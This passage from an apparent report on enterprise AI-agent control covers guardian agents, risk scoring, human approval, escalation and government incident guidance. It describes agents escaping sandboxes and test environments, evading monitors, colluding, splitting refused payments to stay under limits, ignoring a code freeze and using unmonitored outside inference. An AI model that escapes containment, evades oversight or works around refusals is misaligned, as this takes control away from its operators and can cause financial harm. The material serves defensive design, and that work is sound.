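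The guardian may also be less capable than the agent it supervises. A company could give its invoice agent a new model in November and leave the guardian on the old one until spring. A weaker guardian can still be useful because its job is easier. It needs little skill to see that an invoice agent has no reason to open salary records, and it can check network and device records that the agent did not write. It is much harder to judge whether a complicated plan to reschedule 400 payments serves the company, and a guardian that falls behind will fail at such judgments first.

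Supervision also costs money. Microsoft says Project Perception has consumption-based pricing, so a customer that examines more activity can expect to pay more. This gives customers a reason to exempt agents that seem harmless, some of which may seem so only because nobody has examined their records.

### Fixed limits beneath the models

Nadim Abdo, who leads Microsoft's identity and network access business, argues that a model should not be "its own security authority". In TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, he says that the controls on what a model can access, what it can do and whether it may continue must sit outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them. Microsoft calls these controls deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. For instance, software checks a requested file against a list of permitted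 files and refuses access if it isn't there, however good the agent's reasons are.

Project Perception's supervising agents also have limits. A United Nations University commentary on the public preview notes that they have assigned identities and permissions, and that the system records their activity, their recommendations and any human intervention. High-impact actions require a person's approval.

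Fixed limits are a good safeguard against an untrustworthy guardian, as long as the guardian cannot weaken them. Microsoft's design leaves this uncertain, because the decision to block writes can depend on a risk score or a Guardian Agent's judgement, even if the software that blocks them is deterministic. If the score stays low by mistake, that software will work as designed and still allow writes that should have been blocked.

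A company should therefore let Guardian Agents tighten other agents' limits without approval but require a person to loosen them. A guardian that makes mistakes could then delay payments but could not give the invoice agent access to the payroll system. It could still cause serious delays by suspending every finance agent on payday, so the company should also limit how many agents a guardian can stop before someone confirms the decision.

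Running the guardian on a different model from the agent it supervises would also help. Microsoft combines several models in MDASH, its system for finding software vulnerabilities. Models from different developers may still share some faults, because they are trained on similar data, but they are less likely to share all of them.

### Which controls would survive a more capable agent

The opening assumption that agents will not find configuration mistakes is more likely to hold under Microsoft's design than in most companies today, because expiring permissions leave fewer forgotten rights for an agent to discover and containers hide files it doesn't need. But the container's settings, the clerk's own permissions and the company-wide policies can also contain mistakes, and an AGI-level agent would be good at finding them. Project Perception's red agents could find some of them first. This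 is one of the few defences that should improve as models do, provided the company fixes what the red agents report.

A capable enough agent might also escape its container. Microsoft acknowledges that language models are becoming able to escape sandboxes, and it recommends micro-VMs for riskier work. Micro-VMs are still experimental, so a company that wants stronger separation now should put its most capable agents on separate cloud PCs. It would also need to limit the systems those PCs can reach, in case the separation fails.

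A more capable agent would also make human approval a weaker safeguard. Cryptographic proof shows that the finance manager approved a payment plan, but not that she understood it.

Risk scoring has a similar weakness because it relies on harmful actions looking different from normal work. An agent that follows a planted instruction will often look different because it contacts a new address or opens unrelated files. But an agent that is better at accounting than anyone who set up the monitoring could pay slightly inflated invoices from real suppliers, using only its normal permissions and destinations, and its risk score might never rise.

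If the risk score never rises and no approver notices anything, only the fixed limits restrict the agent. The manufacturer's bank interface allows at most €40,000 a day. The agent could therefore misdirect up to €880,000 over 22 working days if someone independently checks the accounts once a month, or up to €200,000 if the check is weekly. A company that cannot accept such a loss should lower the limit or check more often rather than rely on the risk score.

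Microsoft rejects the assumption that agents work alone, since Gallot expects them to collude. Agent 365 can map the connections between agents, and Microsoft wants controls to examine what passes between them. But Dynamic Agent Risk assesses each agent's risk separately, so if one agent adds a supplier and another pays it, both may look normal. A daily limit on total payments would still apply, as would a rule barring two agents that run on the same model from handling both steps.

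The design relies least on the last assumption, that an agent's account of itself is good evidence, because network, device and login records come from systems the agent does not control. These records show what an agent did, but deciding whether that matched the user's intent still takes interpretation.

### Independent evaluation

There appears to be no published independent test of whether a capable agent can get past Microsoft's containers, risk scoring or Guardian Agents. Much of the outside commentary on Project Perception dates from its launch. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* was published on the day of the announcement, a week before customers could try the preview. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) came out the day after the preview opened and raised questions about permissions, accuracy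 and oversight.

Gartner, a research firm that ranks technology suppliers, named Microsoft a Leader among AI agent management platforms in 2026. The ranking may help a buyer choose a supplier, but it does not test containment. Microsoft also cites its experience with its own agents. This shows that it uses these controls on a large scale, but not how often they fail.

A customer can test some of this itself. The manufacturer could put a harmless instruction in a test invoice, asking the agent to open a file it does not need, and measure how long the agent keeps its write access. From inside the container, it could run a connection test and try to open a forbidden folder. It should also disconnect one of the sensors that feed the risk score, which should trigger an alert or a restriction. If the score simply stays low, the system is treating missing data as evidence of low risk.

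## AgentRunner and the escalation of decisions to people

Microsoft's design requires a person to approve high-impact actions. Each request takes someone's time, so a platform has to choose which actions to send for approval. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a system that makes this choice task by task. It runs on a commercial platform that companies with many branches use to manage schedules, training and other operations.

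### How AgentRunner sorts and checks tasks

A model called the Orchestrator assigns each task to one of three tiers. In the Light tier, for simple queries, a Worker model plans the steps and the platform carries them out. The Standard tier, for tasks that change records, adds a Critic, which reviews the plan before the platform carries it out. The Critic is a separate model call with more cautious instructions. The Full tier, for batch changes and tasks that cross brands or locations, adds a Verifier, which checks the result, and a Recovery model, which proposes repairs.

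The tier depends partly on a risk score:

R = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × crossing + 0.15 × failures

"Operation" is 0 for reading, 0.3 for changing one record and 0.7 for a batch change. "Objects" is the number of records affected, scaled from 0 to 1. "Crossing" is 1 if the task spans organisational boundaries, and "failures" is the share of similar tasks that failed in the past 30 days. A task that changes a record is never Light. Tasks that score above 0.60 are in the Full tier.

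If 10% of the invoice agent's recent tasks failed, paying one supplier would score about 0.12 and rescheduling payments to 400 suppliers about 0.51, so both would fall in the Standard tier. The score has no term for money, so a payment of €4,200 and one of €420,000 get the same score. The formula as printed also sends every change to Standard, however high its score, which contradicts the paper's description of the Full tier. A company copying the design should follow the description. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that may suit payments better. It classifies actions by reversibility and potential damage, blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

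AgentRunner's Critic can approve a plan, request changes, reject it, question the user or ask for a stricter tier. If it has not approved the plan after a set number of rounds, the task stops. Every tool call then goes through the ToolGateway, which works in six layers:

1. It checks that the request has the right form.
2. It checks that the user behind the task has permission.
3. It checks that the action stays within the right customer, brand and location.
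4. It scores the risk, and holds medium-risk and high-risk actions until a person confirms them.
5. It looks for duplicates, so that a retry does not pay the same invoice twice.
6. It carries out the action and logs it.

AgentRunner saves its progress in checkpoints, which record the tier, the current phase and the models' opinions. A task waiting for approval can therefore survive a restart. If the invoice agent prepares a payment on Friday, the finance manager can approve it on Monday. By then the supplier may have cancelled the invoice, so the gateway should repeat its checks before paying.

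A task can move to a stricter tier while it runs, for example if the Worker in a Light task selects a tool that changes records. The Worker can never move it back, but the Orchestrator, the model that chose the original tier, can lower it once it considers the risk resolved. An administrator can also lower it by hand.

### Results from the deployment

Pan and Hou evaluated AgentRunner on 537 real tasks they had collected over four weeks. About 40% were queries, and the rest changed records or crossed organisational boundaries.

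| Set-up | Tasks completed successfully | High-risk actions without review | Average time | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent without these controls | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 s | $0.042 |
| Full tier for every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 s | $0.098 |
| AgentRunner without the Critic | 79.3% | 6.3% | 20.8 s | $0.039 |
| AgentRunner | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 s | $0.041 |

AgentRunner put 55% of the tasks in the Light tier and 15% in the Full tier, which explains most of the savings. Pan and Hou attribute its higher success rate to fewer timeouts and fewer unnecessary interruptions on simple tasks.

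The safety figure counts only high-risk actions that received no review, so it leaves out harmful changes that the Critic reviewed and approved. The results also come from the designers' own platform, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.5% figure runs from 0.1% to 1.2%, so the data cannot show whether AgentRunner is safer than using the Full tier for everything.

About 3.4% of tasks, or roughly 18 of the 537, first received the wrong tier. A tier that is too strict does little harm. About 3% of Standard tasks were harmless queries, and these took a median of 4.2 seconds longer than necessary. A tier that is too lenient is more serious, because a Light task has no Critic and escalation corrects the mistake only if something later in the task reveals it.

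### Whether the protection depends on the model

Pan and Hou claim that AgentRunner's governance guarantees hold whichever model a company uses. The claim is true of the checkpoints and of the gateway's permission and scope checks, which apply the same rules to every model's requests, but not of tier assignment, which they admit relies on a model's judgement. If the Orchestrator mistakes a change across several brands for a change to one, the formula will calculate the wrong score.

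The AgentRunner experiment also weakens the claim. Removing the Critic but keeping the gateway raised the share of high-risk actions without review from 0.5% to 6.3%. Much of the measured protection therefore came from the Critic, which is a model, and a company that switches to a weaker one could lose some of that protection. The published comparisons do not test this because they vary the parts of the system and not the models.

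The Critic wrongly objects to between 5% and 8% of the plans it should accept. To reduce interruptions, AgentRunner turns any verdict with reported confidence below 0.6 into a warning that does not block the action. Trusted users can also override the Critic with one click. This is a reasonable compromise for reversible changes. It is riskier for payments, because the Critic may well be unsure about an unfamiliar kind of fraud, and a warning would not stop the payment.

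A company could make tier assignment less dependent on the model by basing the minimum tier on facts that software can read from the tool call, such as the operation, the number of records and the amount. The Orchestrator could then raise the tier but not lower it.

### When authority is missing or sources conflict

A platform also needs rules for what happens when a check fails. Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, proposes a framework for evaluating company agents that includes several responses short of a plain yes or no. For the invoice agent, they might work like this:

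| Problem | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A required approval is missing | Hold and escalate | Prepare an €18,000 payment, but send nothing until the finance manager approves |
| Only part of the request is allowed | Narrow the action | Draft the ledger entry without paying |
| A source is out of date | Quarantine it | Set aside last year's price list and use the current one |
| The agent has no authority to do it | Refuse | Reject a request to edit a supplier's bank details |

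Sure's main example is a $75,000 payment under a policy that requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent's memory shows that the company has paid this vendor before, but an earlier payment does not authorise a new one. The agent prepares the payment, and the platform holds it and issues a receipt recording who asked, which rule applied and why the payment was held. Once the approval arrives, the platform runs the same request again and lets it through.

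In another example, an HR agent finds an outdated leave policy and remembers an exception made for a different employee. The current policy takes precedence, so the agent gives only the approved answer and passes the request for an exception to a person. These rules are sensible, but CAGE-1 is one author's untested proposal. Sure's improved scores for the payment case illustrate the method and do not come from a deployment.

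After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, argues that pursuing an action after the user has effectively said no can be a severe violation of trust. If the bank interface refuses the €18,000 payment, the invoice agent might propose four payments of €4,500, each below the €5,000 limit. The limit should therefore apply to the invoice as well as to each payment.

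Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may look for a safer approach after a refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person. If the harness has no way to ask anyone, it ends the process.

### How many reviewers escalation requires

The number of reviewers on duty has to match the number of escalated actions:

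reviewers = actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour, the platform escalates 2% of them, and each review takes three minutes. The 200 reviews each hour take 600 minutes, enough to keep ten reviewers busy without breaks. Covering every hour of the week would take about 42 people on 40-hour weeks. If the agents take ten times as many actions, the company must either have a hundred reviewers on duty or cut the escalation rate to 0.2%.

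Sending fewer decisions to people means letting software or another model make more of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow actions such as reading files, and edits inside the project go through without a further check. A classifier examines the rest. Its fast first step missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its task, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second step reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

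At 100,000 actions an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce about 400 false alarms an hour, twice as many as ten reviewers could handle, before counting any real problems. Claude Code avoids this by returning blocked actions to the agent first. A company that sends every alarm to a person would need an even more accurate filter or more staff.

OpenAI's programming agent Codex also uses a model in place of most human approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it examines.

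OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends changing the sandbox if too many routine actions need review, rather than teaching the reviewer to accept them. Similarly, if half of the invoice agent's escalations concern rounding differences of less than a euro, the manufacturer could add a fixed rule that accepts these, which would give the finance manager more time for the others.

An agent also has to hold an escalated action until a person answers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists cases in which people regain control only after an action has begun, or try to take over and fail. Similarly, OpenAI's responders acknowledged an alert in September while the run continued. If nobody answers the invoice agent's request, the money should stay in the account and the request should go to a deputy after a set time.

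### Whether approvers catch errors

Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully 1,053 paid testers read such prompts. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

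Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at stake, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. However, the dangerous commands were easier to recognise than many business errors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People outside software did better, but still missed a lot. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these. They might have wanted some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third also let the agent read private messages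 it did not need.

Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw. Yan cautions that participants' rules affected which requests reached them, so this comparison is less reliable than a simple randomised one. But participants reported high control in all three of the study's designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how well they blocked unwanted actions. A company will gain little from standing rules if most of them are set to "ask".

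A reviewer's ability to spot a problem depends considerably on the information in the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines cases such as an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file. The recipient is approved and the request looks normal, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier step.

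They gave 80 volunteers four versions of the approval screen, 20 people to each, and recorded 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
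| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more evidence. It is uncertain whether organising the evidence helped further, since the interval around the difference includes zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, so these volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a clerk who might see one bad payment a month. Even so, reviewers with the best screen approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

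Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

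People may examine larger decisions more closely. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of these rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

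Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and send cases with missing evidence to a person, stating what is missing. In their tests with small models, an automatic gate cut the number of unsafe actions one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs. The manufacturer can check its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake payment request that can never reach the bank. If the finance manager approves it, the company should first ask whether she had the time and evidence to judge it.

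### Work that the reviewer cannot judge

Better evidence helps only if the reviewer can understand it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a speaker says OpenAI hired very experienced software engineers to judge an AI reviewer's comments on code, but they still struggled to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. These engineers had relevant skills and lacked only familiarity with the system. A finance manager assessing a payment plan from an agent better at finance than she is would lack both the familiarity and the skill.

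Dividing the work into smaller steps is a partial remedy. She could approve new payment dates for 20 of the 400 suppliers, wait a month, and compare the cash balance and the suppliers' complaints with the agent's predictions. She could then see whether a prediction was wrong without having to understand the whole plan.

Smaller steps also create more work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) quotes a participant who would rather do a task themselves than check every step an agent makes. Small steps can also look harmless one at a time but cause harm together, as with the raw rows that ended up in the auditor's file. Each new request should therefore state the combined effect of the steps so far. Even this may not be enough for long chains. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both Hossain and colleagues' best screen and the plain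 log.

Checking the outcome is often easier than checking the reasoning. When Pan and Hou removed the Verifier, 15.1% of the tasks the Worker marked complete were unfinished. The Verifier is itself a model, so the invoice agent's payments also need checking against the warehouse's count and the bank's records.

An automatic check has to be accurate enough that people keep using it. OpenAI has a model review every code change proposed in the company, and accepts some missed errors to avoid false alarms, because engineers bypass checks that are slow or noisy. Checks on outcomes also come too late for irreversible actions, and they cover only what someone thought to measure. For example, a payment plan may improve the cash balance for six months but lead suppliers to raise their prices the following year.

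The company can limit how much is at risk from harm that neither the reviewer nor the outcome check detects in time. Sure's $50,000 threshold applies to each payment, so it does not limit the total. The manufacturer could instead cap the total value of payments with unconfirmed outcomes. With a cap of €100,000, the agent could pay suppliers until unconfirmed payments reached that amount. It could then make further payments only as the warehouse confirmed deliveries.

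The cap works even if the finance manager does not follow the agent's reasoning, but it depends on an honest count in the warehouse. It also works only for harm that the company can express as an amount, so it does not cover a disclosure of suppliers' bank details.

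## Government guidance on deploying agents and responding to incidents

A company choosing such limits can start from government advice, which is not binding and mostly dates from 2026. National cyber agencies published advice in the spring and again in August for companies that deploy agents. In October, after agents at four developers had left their test environments, three American agencies added practices for handling incidents.

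### The six-agency guidance for deployers

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* comes from six national cyber agencies. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, and with their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and give a scenario for each:

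| Category | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's rights |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up badly | A support agent relies on permissions checked once, at start-up, and an attacker reaches billing and refunds through it |
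| Behaviour | An agent acts in unexpected or harmful ways | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and tidy the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear subtasks back and forth, accept one another's invented results and pick a bad outside tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an outcome | Several agents approve a payment wrongly, and the scattered logs cannot explain why |

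In the scenarios for privilege, configuration and behaviour, the problem starts with an attacker or a malicious insider. The agencies also describe agents that go wrong by themselves. For example, an agent that has to keep a server running as long as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The agents that left their test environments in the summer behaved more like this server agent than like the procurement agent.

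The procurement scenario also shows a limit of giving each agent a separate identity. Because the attacker acts through a trusted agent, the audit log records a known agent doing its usual work. The manufacturer can identify which agent paid a fraudster, but not who was directing it.

Much of the advice is ordinary security practice, because the agencies want companies to treat agents as part of cyber security and not as a separate subject. Some of it is more specific:

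- The people who design or operate the system decide which actions need human approval. They do not leave this to the agent.
- The platform refuses any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry, and staff regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.
- The platform checks permission at every request.
- Agents cannot write to the logs, and any request to delete logs waits for a person.
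- Other agents can approve actions with moderate stakes, but high-stakes actions also need a person.

AgentRunner only partly follows the advice on approvals because a model chooses how much review each task gets. Approval by other agents works best if they run on different models.

The strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An invoice agent that drafts ledger entries could meet that standard, but one that releases payments probably could not. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, since a company may be able to eliminate the process. The guidance also gives detailed advice on high-impact actions, such as issuing credentials only when the agent needs them, so the agencies seem to expect that many companies will use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

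Current tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reproduce real working conditions. The agencies say these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A company that can't measure how safe an agent is has little basis for giving it more access, so the agencies recommend extending access in phases and withdrawing it after failures.

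ASD's ACSC and its partners conclude that, until tests and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. A company therefore needs less evidence before it acts. The manufacturer can remove its invoice agent's permission to edit suppliers' bank details because the agent could edit them, without having to show that it is likely to.

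### The NCSC's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, told British organisations to start small and to ensure their incident plans cover an agent's failure, misuse or loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. After the summer's incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned in an NCSC statement that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. Interim advice followed on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

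The NCSC wants companies to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose its controls. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three arrangements: people approve actions beforehand, people watch and can intervene, or nobody reviews the agent's work. Companies should also write down what the agent may do, what it must never do, and when it must stop and ask.

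Some of this goes into the prompt, where it can be lost during long tasks. When an agent's working text grows too long, the harness compresses the older parts and can drop an important restriction. After 200 invoices, the manufacturer's agent might no longer have the instruction to leave disputed bills alone. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but it also warns companies not to rely on prompts alone. Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's freeze even though he had repeated the instruction, which supports the warning.

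The technical limits begin with a sandbox that blocks all network connections except those on an allowlist. If an allowlist is too crude, a proxy can hold other connections until a person approves them. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the agent uses a model hosted on the company's premises. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware.

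Few companies will reach the top of the network scale. A company that buys inference has to let its agent contact the provider, and an invoice agent that pays suppliers also has to contact the bank. The company could remove the first connection only by running a model itself, and that model might be less capable than the one it rents. A more realistic aim is an allowlist containing only the provider and the bank.

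Accounts of the advice differ on which deployments need a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine links robust sandboxes to higher-risk deployments, while Turner and Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* both report that agents should always run in one. The stricter version is safer, because a company may underestimate the risk of an agent whose work seems unimportant.

Each agent should have its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as practical. Turner adds that a proxy can insert a credential into a request so that the agent never sees it. For example, when the invoice agent asks the proxy to send a payment, the proxy attaches the bank key. If a planted instruction tells the agent to reveal the key, it can't, because it doesn't have the key. The agent can still ask the proxy for a wrong payment, so the bank's limits remain necessary.

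For higher-risk uses, a named person or group should be responsible for the agent and monitor it in real time. Someone must be able to stop the agent without calling a meeting first. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that a company deploying an agent is taking on "a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". A company may want to run experiments during office hours first, then move to nights and weekends once the controls have worked.

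The NCSC says companies should always be able to "pull the plug" at once. Besides ending the agent's process, they may have to restrict the network and cut the agent off from its model. OpenAI's Control Room does only the last of these. Restricting the network as well would stop any program the agent had left running from contacting the bank.

The NCSC also asks companies to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up or by including identifying details in outgoing messages. This might have helped Hugging Face identify the source of its breach sooner. Such labelling works best when an agent strays by accident while using its normal connection. If an agent gets out through someone else's account, its activity appears under the account holder's name.

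### From emergency planning to the ten practices

American work on incidents first focused on larger disasters. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) considered failures that could disrupt essential services. They defined loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They wanted emergency protocols ready before such an event.

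The White House's AI Action Plan, also published in July 2025, instructed the government to promote the inclusion of AI in existing incident-response doctrine for both public and private organisations (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The plan gave the leading role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. The programme included a talk on where existing practices are useful and where they may fail (NIST, 2026).

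On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". These begin with much smaller events than RAND's emergencies, including a single unauthorised payment. That makes them more useful to most organisations, which can practise responding to small failures but not to a catastrophe. Two of the three agencies had already helped write the six-agency guidance in the spring, which lawyer Frances Green overlooks when she calls the October publication, in the National Law Review, the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents.

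"Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not superhuman ability. An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September directs executive agencies to use the term, shortened to SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the term covers the same technologies that federal law defines as AI, and the order applies to official communications and documents other than statutes. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the order's number as 14434. The term therefore includes ordinary agents, such as the manufacturer's invoice agent or one that sorts email.

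The agencies did have unusually capable systems in mind, which they describe separately as "highly capable" agents. Their main audience is organisations that train or evaluate such agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards. The practices "may also apply" to deployers. A manufacturer does not train models, but it tests new versions of its invoice agent and then lets the agent work largely unsupervised, so most of the practices are of some use to it.

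### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

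"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, even though the operator never wanted it. They treat a deliberately backdoored model, one that someone has altered to misbehave, in the same way. For the invoice agent, the definitions might work out as follows:

| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
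|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a leftover permission to change a supplier's bank details and complete a payment | Control incident | Nobody told it to, and it bypassed the fraud check |
| The agent tries the same change, but the vendor database refuses | Near-miss | With a different setting, it would have succeeded |
| Text planted in an invoice leads the agent to pay a fraudster | Cybersecurity incident only | An attacker supplied the instruction |
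| The finance manager tells the agent to pay the wrong supplier | Neither | The operator supplied the instruction |
| The agent misreads an amount and underpays by €10 | Neither | It made an error but stayed within its limits |

The policies can be explicit or implicit, so an agent may cause a control incident by breaking a rule that nobody wrote down. Implicit rules are also easier to dispute afterwards, so the manufacturer will have fewer arguments about whether its agent exceeded its task if it has described the task in writing.

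Green explains how a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, differs from the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when one company's agent breaks into another company's servers. A control incident can also happen without a break-in. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves machinery without authority, contacts outsiders or makes an unauthorised financial transaction.

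### Preparing and detecting

The ten practices cover five stages. iXBT reports that no stage has priority over the others and that the agencies compiled the checklist entirely from existing methods.

To prepare, operators should design technical controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Most companies today design their safeguards on the opposite assumption. Operators should grant access on the principle of least privilege and route network traffic through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway. Where possible, they should also run the agent on single-use infrastructure, such as a virtual machine that the platform deletes after each task, along with anything the agent left on it.

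Operators should also look for ways an agent could persist after someone stops it. The agencies are most concerned about copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and about unmonitored inference. Deployers rarely hold the weights, but unmonitored inference could affect deployers too. OpenAI's agent found a source of unmonitored inference in September when it sent questions to an outside chatbot. If the invoice agent could do the same, it might get help with its next step even after the manufacturer's gateway had cut it off.

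Both people and AI systems should try to defeat the controls before anyone relies on them. Operators should use AI for these tests only where an action outside its task could not harm critical systems. This condition is sensible because security tests caused the summer's breaches.

Organisational preparation includes drills, an incident severity scale, outside auditors and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Operators should also assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and begin only if senior leadership is satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves work, but a false assumption in it then affects all of them. A deployer should repeat the assessment whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions.

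For detection, the operator first defines each agent's intended boundary and scope of action, then monitors four layers: the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. Suppose the invoice agent copies the vendor list to an outside address. The model's reasoning might mention the plan, the harness would record the tool call, the host would log the file access, and the network record would show the destination. If the network record shows a transfer but the harness has no matching call, the agent may be using a route that nobody intended.

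A cheaper check is a canary, which is bait such as a false password or a record that no legitimate task touches. Any use of it suggests that an agent has gone beyond its limits. The manufacturer could put an invented customer list in a folder that the invoice agent has no reason to open. False alarms should be rare, although a curious employee could set one off.

The other detection practice is to test and protect the monitors. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. Operators should also treat the text a monitor examines as a possible attack on it. If the monitor is a model, an agent's output could mislead it just as an instruction planted in an invoice can mislead the agent.

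### Responding and recovering

An operator responding to an incident has to stop the activity and preserve evidence. The evidence includes the model's weights and saved versions, its working environment, network logs, and tamper-evident, time-stamped records of its reasoning and tool calls. It also includes rejected actions. If a bank's interface rejected forty payments before accepting one, investigators would learn more about what the agent was trying to do from the rejected payments than from the accepted one.

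Single-use machines make this harder, because the platform may delete the evidence along with the machine. The manufacturer should copy logs elsewhere while the agent works, and suspend automatic deletion once there is an alert. It also can't preserve model weights it doesn't hold, so its contract should require the provider to keep the relevant model version available. An investigator who has to use a later version may be unable to reproduce what happened.

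People should verify the important facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, since related models may share the agent's errors.

Operators should stop the activity by shutting down the affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. They should also have shutdown policies for control failures, monitor tampering and monitor outages. OpenAI's research jobs similarly stop during a Control Room outage.

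It is hard to decide how many other agents count as similar. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns in its work on incident response that failing to understand the scope of an incident can lead organizations to suspend entire systems unnecessarily. The manufacturer can prepare by recording which agents share a model, a connector or a set of credentials. If the invoice agent gets past the bank connector, the manufacturer can then pause the other agents that use that connector and leave the delivery-scheduling agent running.

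The operator then revokes the credentials that the agent accessed, rebuilds the compromised systems, and removes hidden communication channels and any code that could let the agent return. iXBT emphasises that the operator should find the root cause as well as repair the weakness that the agent used. After its July outage, OpenAI only repaired the weakness.

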